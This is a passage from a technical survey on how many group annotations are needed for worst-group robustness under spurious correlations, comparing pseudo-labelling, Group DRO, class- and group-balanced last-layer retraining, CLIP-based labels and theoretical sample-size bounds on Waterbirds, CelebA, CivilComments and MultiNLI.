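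On CelebA, increasing the annotations from 16 to 64 per group barely improved accuracy, which stayed five points below Group DRO's. Spread Spurious Attribute did better there, though its predictor was no more accurate on its worst group, so pseudo-label quality does not obviously explain the gap. Tuning may explain part of it, because Sohoni and colleagues chose the settings anew for every draw using only the annotated validation images, which is closer to what a practitioner could do.

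The numbers per group also understate the true budgets. The validation set needs as many annotations per group as the training set, so 32 per group means 256 images across CelebA's four groups. This total excludes the annotations needed to find those images. Finding 32 blond men in each set by going through the blond people in random order would bring the total to roughly 1,200 annotations.

### How much do wrong pseudo-labels matter?

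The CelebA figures show how inaccurate the pseudo-labels can be. At the 5% budget, Nam and colleagues' predictor correctly classified 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. If these rates hold across the training set, it would label about 1,050 of the 1,387 blond men correctly, but it would also label about 1,670 blond women as men. Group DRO would then train on a "blond men" group made up mostly of women.

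Even so, actual men make up about 39% of that pseudo-group, compared with 6% of all blond people in the training set. When Group DRO gives the pseudo-group more weight, blond men gain far more influence than under standard training.

By the same calculation, group-wise thresholds reduce the number of blond men labelled as women from about 450 to 340, but raise the number of blond women labelled as men from about 370 to 1,670. The more elaborate training may not improve robustness when few examples are annotated. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) trained a predictor on the annotated 5% alone and ran Group DRO on the labels it predicted. Worst-group accuracy was 87.5% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, slightly above the 87.1% and 86.7% of Spread Spurious Attribute.

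Sohoni and colleagues proved a bound that links the predictor's errors to the final classifier. Let *r* be the highest error rate of the predictor on any group, *q* the share of the rarest group, and *n* the number of training examples. With high probability, the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The error rate is divided by *q* because a small group is easily swamped. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are in the rare group, and the predictor wrongly places 1% of the others there. That adds about 10 examples, so half the pseudo-group is wrong.

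With *m* annotated examples, and assuming that one of the models considered is a perfect predictor, the bound becomes Õ(1/(*q*√*m*)). Group DRO trained on the annotated examples alone has a smaller bound, Õ(1/√(*qm*)). For a group that makes up 1% of the data, it is ten times smaller, ignoring constants. The theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer spreading the labels, although BARACK beat Group DRO trained on the annotated images alone at every budget tested.

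If the errors are random, meaning that within each true group mislabelled examples are no harder to classify than the others, the worst-group loss is also at most that of standard training plus a small term. To check whether real errors behave this way, Sohoni and colleagues randomly flipped true group labels at the predictor's error rates for each pair of groups. Group DRO usually did about as well with the predictor's labels as with the flipped ones, except on U-MNIST with few annotations, where the predictor's errors did more harm.

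A better predictor can still improve the final classifier. With eight annotated images per group on U-CIFAR10, training the predictor on unannotated images as well raised its worst-group accuracy from 42.9% to 83.7% and the final classifier's from 90.4% to 94.0%.

Inferred labels can also contain too many errors. Delzer and Bender inferred groups with SpRAy, which clusters images by the parts that influenced a network's decision. In the worst case, only 20% of the labels for a minority group were right, and correction methods usually worked worse with SpRAy's labels than with true ones.

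Wrong labels tend to do more damage than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tests both on a version of CelebA. Instead of worst-group accuracy, it measures the gap between two demographic groups in how often the model gives the positive answer. The gap was 52.8 points after standard training. *FairSplit*'s method reduced it to 28.0 with 30% of the attribute labels missing and to 28.3 with 10% of them wrong. With 30% wrong, the gap was 53.1, about the same as after standard training.

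Keeping the predictor's uncertainty can limit the damage. Ghosal and Li replace each pseudo-label with a probability for each group, so an image that is 70% likely to show a man counts 0.7 towards the men's average loss and 0.3 towards the women's. Using 5% of the validation set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds, and to 89.4% on CelebA. With 10%, it was 90.3% and 90.6%, about the same as last-layer retraining. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021) proposes the cruder remedy of assigning a random group label when the predictor's confidence is below a threshold.

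### Optimising against the worst consistent assignment

It is also possible to avoid predicting group labels at all. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, have a privacy reason to do so: a predicted gender or ethnicity may be wrong, and it may reveal something a person chose not to disclose. Their method, Worst-off DRO, considers every way of filling in the missing labels that fits what is known, and trains against the worst one:

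$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\hat g\in\mathcal{C}}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{|\{i:\hat g_i=g\}|}\sum_{i:\hat g_i=g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

The set 𝒞 contains the assignments *ĝ* that agree with all existing annotations and give each group roughly its expected share of the data. If the true assignment is in 𝒞, the objective is at least as high as that of Group DRO with full annotations, so minimizing it also limits the true worst-group loss.

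That guarantee can be loose for rare groups. The group shares have to be estimated from the annotated examples, and the bound on their error depends only on the number of annotations. With 8,030 annotations on CelebA, 95% confidence requires a tolerance of about 1.5 percentage points. Blond men are 0.9% of the training set, so the constraint would barely restrict their share.

In the experiments, about 10% of the training set had annotations. The table gives accuracy on the minority group.

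| Method | Waterbirds (508 annotated) | CelebA (8,030 annotated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 60% | 45% |
| Group DRO on annotated examples only | 44% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all annotations | 83% | 80% |

Worst-off DRO recovered 5 of the 23 points between standard training and Group DRO on Waterbirds, and 4 of 35 on CelebA. The worst assignment tends to put examples with a high loss into small groups that already have a high weight, whatever their background or gender, so the method often just emphasises difficult examples. A baseline that does this without any group annotations also reached 65% on Waterbirds, though only 39% on CelebA. Not predicting the attribute may be right when it is sensitive, but these results suggest that doing so lowers accuracy considerably.

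### Newer methods with very small budgets

Large pretrained networks make it possible to spread labels without training a predictor. *SpurCon* turns each image into a vector with a frozen encoder. It averages the vectors of the annotated images for each attribute value, then gives every other image the value whose average is closest. On Waterbirds, accuracy changed little when more than 10 images per group were annotated.

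*SpurCon* uses those pseudo-labels to train a small network to give similar vectors to images of the same class with different attribute values. With 40 annotated images, it reached 87.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A simpler method uses the same pseudo-labels to give rare groups more weight when fitting a linear classifier on the frozen vectors, which is close to last-layer retraining with the same number of annotations. It reached 79.4%, compared with 58.1% without the weights. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which medical devices are the spurious attribute, the simpler method did almost as well as the full one, with 71.0% against 73.0%.

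Averaging the annotated images also reduces the effect of wrong annotations. On ISIC 2020, where the spurious attribute is a ruler in the picture, *SpurCon* had a worst-group accuracy of 65.0%. This fell to 64.0% when 10% of the hand-made annotations were wrong, and to 60.8% when 10% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With 20% of the hand-made annotations wrong, it was 58.9%, no better than the weighted linear classifier with correct annotations.

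Simpler ways of spreading labels work less reliably on complex images. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) clusters images by their raw pixels and gives every image in a cluster the attribute most common among the cluster's annotated images. Some of the fairness benefit remained with as few as 5% of the labels, but more of it was lost on the more complex datasets.

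*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, which uses a small reference set to reweight the training data instead of assigning pseudo-labels. POTER reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images, compared with 90.9% with 599. The count of about 60 excludes the group annotations that POTER uses for model selection.

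*SpurCon*'s 40 annotations are also a minimum, because 40 is enough only if an expert can pick out ten examples of each group. In the CheXpert training and validation data, only 221 of 17,492 scans without a finding show a medical device, and only 690 of 16,708 scans with a collapsed lung show none. Finding ten scans of each of these two kinds by examining scans in random order would take about 1,000 annotations.

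## How much of the gain needs group labels at all?

A small set of group annotations is worth collecting only if it improves worst-group robustness beyond what class labels alone achieve. On two of the four benchmarks, retraining the last layer with balanced classes does about as well as retraining it with balanced groups. On the other two, balancing the groups adds 6 and 13 points, though some of that gain is possible without annotating the training data.

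### Balancing classes instead of groups

LaBonte and colleagues compared group-balanced and class-balanced retraining on the same held-out data, half of each validation set. The first samples every group equally often, while the second samples every class equally often and requires no group annotations, even for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, using the four-group version of CivilComments.

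| Dataset | Standard training | Last layer, no balancing | Last layer, balanced classes | Last layer, balanced groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.4 | 88.0 | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 92.4 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | 44.1 | 41.9 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 87.0 ± 1.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.8 | 57.6 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 81.8 ± 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 | 64.6 | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

On CelebA, balancing the classes gives about two-thirds of the gain that group-balanced retraining gives over standard training. On CivilComments it gives about nine-tenths, and on MultiNLI none.

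The group counts in the validation sets explain most of this pattern. The next table shows the smallest group's share of the data under each kind of balance.

| Dataset | No balancing | Balanced classes | Balanced groups | Points added by group labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | −0.2 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 13.3 |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25.0% | 1.4 |
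| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 6.1 |

In CivilComments, only 11% of the comments are toxic, but both classes contain plenty of comments that mention an identity and plenty that don't, so balancing the classes brings the groups close to equal size. In CelebA, few people are blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men. Balancing the classes corrects only the first imbalance. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

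Group labels therefore add most when a group is rare within its class. A developer can estimate how rare a group is by labeling a small random sample of the class before deciding whether to label more. Among 100 randomly chosen blond people from CelebA, for example, about six would be men.

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about the value of group labels, because the groups in its validation set are already balanced within each class. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, which makes the two methods nearly the same procedure. When LaBonte and colleagues held out part of the training set instead, class-balanced retraining reached only 77.4%. The validation set's balance also affects how to interpret the small budgets that Nguyen and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Their 60 annotated validation images gave 88.8%, but about 600 validation images with class labels alone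 give 92.6%.

A few minority examples can make up much of the difference between class balance and group balance. LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the classes balanced and the total fixed. On CelebA, cutting the worst group to a quarter of its balanced size left 23 blond men, so they used 161 blond women to keep the class the same size. Averaged over the four datasets, a quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the full amount's improvement over standard training.

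### Holding out 5% of the training data

Class-balanced retraining needs examples the network has not trained on, and a developer may have no spare data. LaBonte and colleagues therefore split the training set at random, trained the network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. They compared this with class-balanced training of the whole network on all the data, and with retraining the last layer on data the network had already seen.

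| Dataset | Whole network, all data | Last layer, data already seen | Last layer, held-out data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

The held-out figures are the best over four splits, so they may be slightly optimistic. LaBonte and colleagues called the improvement a "free lunch" because it requires no extra data or annotations, but they did not establish its cause.

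Hill and colleagues trace much of the gain from class-balanced last-layer retraining to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rare class more often, which can seriously harm the training of a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids the problem because the features stay fixed. When Hill and colleagues chose the best balancing method for the whole network, it usually reached about the same worst-group accuracy as class-balanced last-layer retraining.

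The split is still useful for a network already trained without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining worked about equally well whether or not the classes were balanced in the first stage, so the developer does not have to repeat that stage.

On MultiNLI, the split lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.4 points. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the network still needed the withheld data. They note that adding held-out data to standard training raised worst-group accuracy from 67.4% to 69.2%, whereas extra data from the same distribution did not help much on the other datasets.

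Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Even when they trained the network on the full MultiNLI training set and retrained the last layer on validation data, worst-group accuracy was 64.7%, below the 67.4% of standard training. The rise to 69.2% is also smaller than the variation between runs. A simpler explanation is that MultiNLI has no class imbalance to correct, so retraining refits the last layer on less data without improving group balance.

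### Weighting examples by the network's errors

Class labels cannot reveal which blond people are men, but a network's errors give some indication. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use those errors to weight the examples for last-layer retraining:

1. Train the network on 80% of the training set with standard training.
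2. Run the other 20% through the network and record p̂<sub>i</sub>, the probability it gives to the correct class of example *i*.
3. Give each of these *M* examples the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

4. Refit the last layer with the weighted loss, plus a penalty λ on the squared distance from its original weights.

The factor β<sub>y</sub> is one divided by the number of examples in class *y*, so γ = 0 gives ordinary class-balanced retraining. A larger γ shifts weight towards examples the network gets wrong. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct class the network gave a probability of 5% weighs about 52 times as much as one from the same class that it gave 95%. On Waterbirds, this value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training set range from 1% to 73%.

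The table compares worst-group accuracy with published results for standard training and deep feature reweighting. CivilComments is the version with sixteen overlapping groups. In the chest X-ray dataset, the class is pneumonia and the spurious attribute is which of two collections the image came from.

| Dataset | Standard training | Automatic feature reweighting | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
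| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

The benefit of weighting by error is clearest on MultiNLI, where balancing the classes had no effect but weighting by error recovered 5.5 of the 6.8 points between standard training and deep feature reweighting. The Waterbirds result is stronger evidence than the 92.6% from class-balanced retraining because the reweighting set came from the skewed training data.

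CelebA has the largest remaining gap in points. The network misclassifies many blond women as well as blond men, and the training set has 16 times as many blond women. Any weighting by error that gives blond men enough influence gives blond women too much, and accuracy on non-blond people falls. Qiu and colleagues trained a second network to find better weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the retrained last layer reached 86%, so about four points depended on information that the predictions and class labels did not contain.

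Correct-N-Contrast uses the errors without reweighting. It trains a second network to give similar features to examples of the same class that the first network classified differently. Its published worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 88.8%, about the same as deep feature reweighting. But it takes about 6.5 times as long as standard training, while automatic feature reweighting takes only 6% longer.

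Both methods still use group annotations in the validation set. Qiu and colleagues chose γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, tuning with five annotated images worked almost as well as tuning with the whole validation set, whereas deep feature reweighting fitted to five images did worse than standard training. Five images can be enough for tuning because γ matters little on this dataset. Every value tested between 0 and 30 clearly beat standard training.

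### Inferring groups by comparing two datasets

Another source of information is a second dataset in which the spurious correlation has a different strength. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use this in a method called GIC. Its attribute predictor, with parameters *w*, assigns each example a value *â* and minimises

$$H(y,\hat a_w)\;-\;\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid \hat a_w)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid \hat a_w)\big)$$

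The cross-entropy *H* is low when *â* predicts the class well in the training data. The KL divergence measures how much the relation between *â* and the class differs between the two datasets, and η sets its weight. Together, the two terms favour a property that predicts the class in one dataset but not in the other.

On Waterbirds, 85% of training images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 22% in the validation set. The bird's shape predicts the class equally well in both sets, so it contributes nothing to the second term. If the correlation between background and class is also equally strong in both, the background contributes nothing to that term either, and the predictor becomes an ordinary classifier.

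The comparison data can be a validation set or unlabelled test data. A developer with neither can resample the training set to raise or lower the share of examples that a standard network misclassifies.

The loss in accuracy from inferred labels depends on how the final model uses them. Han and Zou tried Group DRO and LISA, which blends pairs of images that share a class but differ in the spurious attribute, or share the attribute but differ in class.

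| Final training method | Waterbirds, inferred groups | Waterbirds, true groups | CelebA, inferred groups | CelebA, true groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 80.2% | 89.9% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| LISA | 86.3% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

With LISA, the gap was also negligible on CivilComments (72.5% against 72.6%). With Group DRO, true labels added 10 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA.

The errors in the inferred labels suggest a reason. On CelebA, 91.7% of the wrong gender labels marked women as men, typically women with short hair. These errors weaken methods that give the "blond men" group more weight. They do less harm to methods that blend images, because a blond woman with short hair still helps to break the link between blond hair and the features typical of women in the dataset.

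GIC infers the groups without group annotations, but Han and Zou used the annotated validation set to decide how long to train the final model. Their tests showed that this choice mattered. GIC can therefore replace training-set annotations, but it has not removed the need for validation annotations.

### Group labels from vision-language and language models

If a developer can name the spurious attribute, an existing model may be able to label it. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, represents images and texts as vectors that can be compared directly. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to compare each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", then labeled it with the attribute in the closer description.

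They then trained a classifier on top of CLIP's fixed image features, giving more weight to small groups and to groups with many errors. To measure how much wrong labels hurt the results, they repeated the training with true labels and the same settings. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog pictures in which the spurious attribute is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

| Dataset | Accuracy of CLIP's attribute labels, worst group | Final worst-group accuracy, CLIP labels | Final worst-group accuracy, true labels |
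|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 97.1% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| MetaShift | 85.3% | 93.8% | 92.3% |

True labels added at most 0.6 points over CLIP's labels, even on Waterbirds, where more than a quarter of CLIP's labels for one group were wrong. MetaShift is a weak test of label quality, because labels from simple clustering also gave 92.3% there, although they were right for only 13.3% of one group. On Waterbirds, the clustering labels gave only 47.8%.

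Training took 3.5 to 9.3 minutes once the image features were available. Jiang and colleagues used CLIP's labels for validation as well, so the method required no human group annotations. This baseline is hard to beat on CelebA, where Nguyen and colleagues scored only half a point higher, at 88.9%, with 993 annotated images and a different network.

The result depends on an attribute that CLIP recognises and that words can describe. Gender and outdoor scenery are favourable cases. A developer with a less familiar attribute would have to check a sample of the labels by hand. At a label accuracy of 72%, an estimate from 100 images in a group would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

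CLIP can also help when nobody has named the attribute. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes from each image's features the directions that correspond to the class names, then trains a classifier on what remains. On Waterbirds, this classifier has less information about the bird and relies more on the background, so its errors help identify the minority groups. The errors included 80.4% of the worst group's training images (45 of the 56 waterbirds on land), but only 44.3% of the images the method singled out belonged to that group. The corresponding figures for Just Train Twice were 78.6% and 24.1%.

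A language model can propose the attribute itself. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) finds the captions or medical report sentences that best match the difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images. GPT-4o then uses these sentences to suggest attributes the classifier may depend on, such as the chest tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. An image-text model labels the held-out images for each attribute, and *LADDER* retrains a separate last layer for each attribute on a balanced set.

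The language model cost about $28 in total. Before retraining, domain experts review a list of proposed attributes instead of annotating every image. In medicine, however, the method worked better with radiologists' reports than with machine-generated descriptions, so it still draws on expert work done for another purpose.

*LADDER*'s worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.2% and 87.1% for deep feature reweighting in the same experiments. The CelebA result is better evidence, because balancing the Waterbirds validation set requires no group labels. But *LADDER*'s advantage on CelebA shrinks to 0.6 points when compared with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for deep feature reweighting. On chest X-rays, *LADDER*'s accuracy for patients with a collapsed lung but no chest tube was 76.2%, compared with 70.5% for deep feature reweighting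 and 60.3% for standard training.

Attributes proposed by a language model can also make a classifier worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests several methods on UrbanCars, a benchmark with more than one spurious attribute. Every method that took its attribute from a language model did worse than an ordinary linear classifier on all four measures, including overall accuracy. But Ghosh and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, *LADDER* outperformed a method designed for several spurious attributes. The failure may therefore depend on how a method uses the language model's suggestions.

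## How does the budget grow as groups become rarer and more numerous?

When a developer needs group annotations, most of the budget goes to finding examples of the rarest group. The total budget depends on how rare that group is and how many of its examples the method needs. Each additional attribute creates more groups, and some of them are usually rarer than the existing ones.

### The cost of finding *k* examples

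If a group makes up a share *p* of the data, finding *k* of its examples by annotating at random takes on average

$$\frac{k}{p}\ \text{annotations.}$$

In any dataset, halving a group's share of the examples roughly doubles the number of random annotations needed, on average, to find a given number of its members. In CelebA's validation set, 182 of the 19,867 images show blond men, so finding 25 of them takes about 2,730 annotations. But the class labels already exist, and only 3,056 images show blond people. A developer who records gender only in those images needs about 420 annotations (25 × 3,056 / 182).

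A group's share of the data is its class's share multiplied by the group's share within that class. The class labels are already known, so annotating only images from that class removes the first factor. Blond people are 15% of the images, so finding the same number of blond men takes 6.5 times fewer annotations. The blond men found this way are still a random sample of all blond men, so restricting the search does not bias a method that balances the groups afterwards.

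The next table applies this to the group counts that LaBonte and colleagues list. It uses the validation set for every dataset except Waterbirds, where it uses the training set because the validation set is artificially balanced. The last column adds up, over the classes, the annotations needed to find 25 examples of each class's rarest group.

| Dataset | Smallest group | Share of data | Share of class | 25 examples, at random | 25 examples, within the class | 25 of every group, class by class |
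|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | 1.2% | 5.0% | 2,140 | 500 | 1,000 |
| CelebA | blond, male | 0.9% | 6.0% | 2,730 | 420 | 470 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 41.8% | 540 | 60 | 130 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3,360 | 1,120 | 2,130 |

Annotating class by class saves fewer annotations when several classes contain a rare group. On Waterbirds, landbirds on water are as rare among landbirds as waterbirds on land are among waterbirds. Random annotation finds both groups in the same pass, so using the class labels only halves the number of annotations needed for a balanced set.

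Nam and colleagues used one of the smallest Waterbirds budgets, training the predictor for Spread Spurious Attribute on 58 validation images, 6 of them from the worst group, waterbirds on land. By the same calculation, finding six such images in the training set would take about 510 random annotations, or about 120 if only waterbirds were annotated.

These figures are averages, so an annotation budget needs a margin. A 95% chance of finding at least 25 examples of a rare group takes about 35% more annotations than the average, *k*/*p*. Finding at least 10 examples with the same probability takes about 57% more, and finding at least one takes three times the average.

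### When the group is known only after paying

Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, study a collector who learns an example's group only after paying for it. The collector wants to estimate averages and can draw from several sources, which differ in price and in their mixture of groups. Suppose group *z* has a share *p<sub>z</sub>* of the *n* examples collected and a weight *q<sub>z</sub>* in the target population. The effective sample size is

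$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_z q_z^2/p_z}$$

The best plan maximises this number within the budget, then averages the outcomes within each group before combining them. Harding and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, no other plan has a lower worst-case error.

For CelebA's four groups with equal weights, the sum in the denominator is about 7.5, and blond men account for 90% of it. So 2,730 random annotations are worth about as much as 360 images divided equally between the groups. If the developer treats blond and non-blond people as two sources, the formula assigns about two-thirds of the annotations to images of blond people. The same 2,730 annotations are then worth about as much as 1,130 images divided equally between the groups.

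Prices can change the best plan too. In one of the paper's examples, a study has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A rural clinic with the same proportion charges $2 per patient, and an urban clinic where 80% are active charges $1. The best plan is to measure 424 patients at the rural clinic and 152 at the urban clinic, rather than spend everything on 500 rural patients, who would match the state's proportion.

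The theory is less complete for classifiers. The upper and lower bounds on the error both depend on the effective sample size, but they differ by a factor of four when there are four equally weighted groups. The classifier in this analysis also receives the group as an input, which a bird classifier normally would not.

### How many minority examples are enough?

The *k*/*p* rule gives the annotation budget for *k* examples, but not the *k* that a method needs. LaBonte and colleagues measured this most directly, in an ablation that replaced part of the worst group in a group-balanced reweighting set with other examples of the same class. Where two groups did about equally badly, they reduced both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

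| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training, for comparison | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

LaBonte and colleagues report that the first quarter accounts for 67% of the gain on average, but the figures in their appendix average 56%: 6.7% for Waterbirds, 76.5% for CelebA, 95.1% for CivilComments and 44.4% for MultiNLI.

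Neither average is a good guide to a new dataset. On MultiNLI, the full gain is only 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, where balancing the classes is almost enough by itself, adding worst-group comments barely changes the result. On Waterbirds, retraining with an eighth of the worst-group data was 9 points worse than not retraining at all, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to having fewer than ten worst-group images.

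CelebA is the most useful case for planning because accuracy there depends strongly on the number of blond men. The full set had 92. The table also shows how many validation examples one would have to annotate to find each number of blond men.

| Blond men | Worst-group accuracy | Annotations, at random | Annotations, blond people only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 72.0% | 1,310 | 200 |
| 23 | 78.2% | 2,510 | 390 |
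| 46 | 83.7% | 5,020 | 770 |
| 92 | 88.7% | 10,040 | 1,540 |

Each doubling of the annotation budget added 5 to 6 points. The last 5 points therefore required as many new annotations as had already been used, and accuracy had not levelled off at 92. This pattern comes from three runs per setting on a single dataset, so it may not generalize.

It probably also overstates how many blond men a method that can use group labels needs, because the ablation changes their number and their weight together. When 23 of the 184 blond people are men, the men have an eighth of the class's influence. A developer who knows the groups can correct the weight. Nguyen and colleagues did so by applying Group DRO to the last layer, and reached 88.9% with about nine blond men.

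### Can majority examples make up for a shortage?

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) prove in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that, in the worst case, no algorithm can learn what it needs for worst-group robustness from majority examples, even though these are easy to obtain.

In their setting, each example has a single feature between 0 and 1. The algorithm knows which examples belong to the minority, and the test data contain both groups equally. The only other assumption is that the relevant probabilities change gradually with the feature. When the minority group is one of the two classes, every algorithm faces some problem on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

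$$\frac{1}{600}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear, so even an unlimited supply would not remove this error.

A simple algorithm achieves the same rate. It discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size, divides the range of the feature into about *n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup> intervals, and predicts the more common class in each. Its excess error is at most a constant times 1/*n*<sub>min</sub><sup>1/3</sup>. At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples.

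The second theorem is closer to spurious correlations. It covers two groups that contain different kinds of input but have the same relation between input and class. Let τ measure how much the inputs of the two groups overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical distributions). The lower bound is then

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\tau)\,n_{\min}+\tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big]^{1/3}}$$

Majority examples start to matter when τ is large compared with *n*<sub>min</sub>/*n*<sub>maj</sub>. In the Waterbirds training set, that ratio is about 5%. But the overlap between two sets of photographs is hard to measure, so the theorem doesn't directly give a budget.

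Experiments mostly agree with the theory. Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, and tested classifiers on equal numbers of each. Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cat pictures made little difference and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original proportion was less than 2 points better than adding dog pictures alone.

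MultiNLI is an exception. Idrissi and colleagues found that discarding examples until the groups were equal in size gave 68.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the best method, so the discarded sentence pairs were evidently useful. This fits the theorem if pairs with and without a negation word overlap heavily, which is plausible because they can differ by only that word.

The exponent of 1/3 does not reliably predict how error falls in real networks. In the CelebA ablation, the error on blond men fell by 22%, 25% and 31% with successive doublings, whereas the worst-case rate would give 21% each time. A pretrained network starts with features that already describe hair and faces, which the theorem does not assume.

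### The number of features matters too

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) analyse last-layer retraining. They assume that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, and that the last layer fits *d* feature weights to *n* examples with a squared loss, where both numbers are large and *d* is smaller than *n*. The minority class has *n*<sub>+</sub> of the examples and the majority class has *n*<sub>−</sub>.

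Giving minority examples more weight can equalise the two classes' error rates only if

$$n_+>\frac{d}{2}$$

For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the condition requires more than 1,024 minority examples. Deep feature reweighting needed only 133 per group on Waterbirds, so the condition is too strict for that method. One likely reason is the L1 penalty, which left only about 700 features in use. The theory has no such penalty and assumes that all features are equally variable, whereas the features of real images vary mainly in fewer directions.

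If the condition holds, the best weight gives a worst-class error of

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{d}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

Here *s* is the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. More majority examples shrink only the second fraction in Δ. With *s* = 2 and unlimited majority examples, the error is 4.6% when *n*<sub>+</sub> equals *d*, 3.3% when it is twice *d* and 2.7% when it is four times *d*. The lowest possible error is 2.3%, so each doubling of *n*<sub>+</sub> removes roughly half of the excess error. The excess falls much faster than the worst-case rate because Gaussian clouds are a far simpler problem.

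Discarding majority examples until the classes are equal in size changes Δ to *d*/(2*n*<sub>+</sub>). By this formula, a developer who discards majority examples needs up to twice as many minority examples as one who keeps them all and chooses the best weight.

That weight is larger than the usual one, the ratio of the class sizes. If the minority is 20% of the data and *d* is a fifth of *n*, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. On CelebA, with straight hair as the minority class, Stromberg and colleagues also found that smaller retraining sets needed larger weights. This might help explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got better results on CelebA by discarding examples than by sampling the rare group more often, although other parts of the procedure differed. The formulas cover two classes, so applying them to groups is an extrapolation.

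### How the number of groups enters

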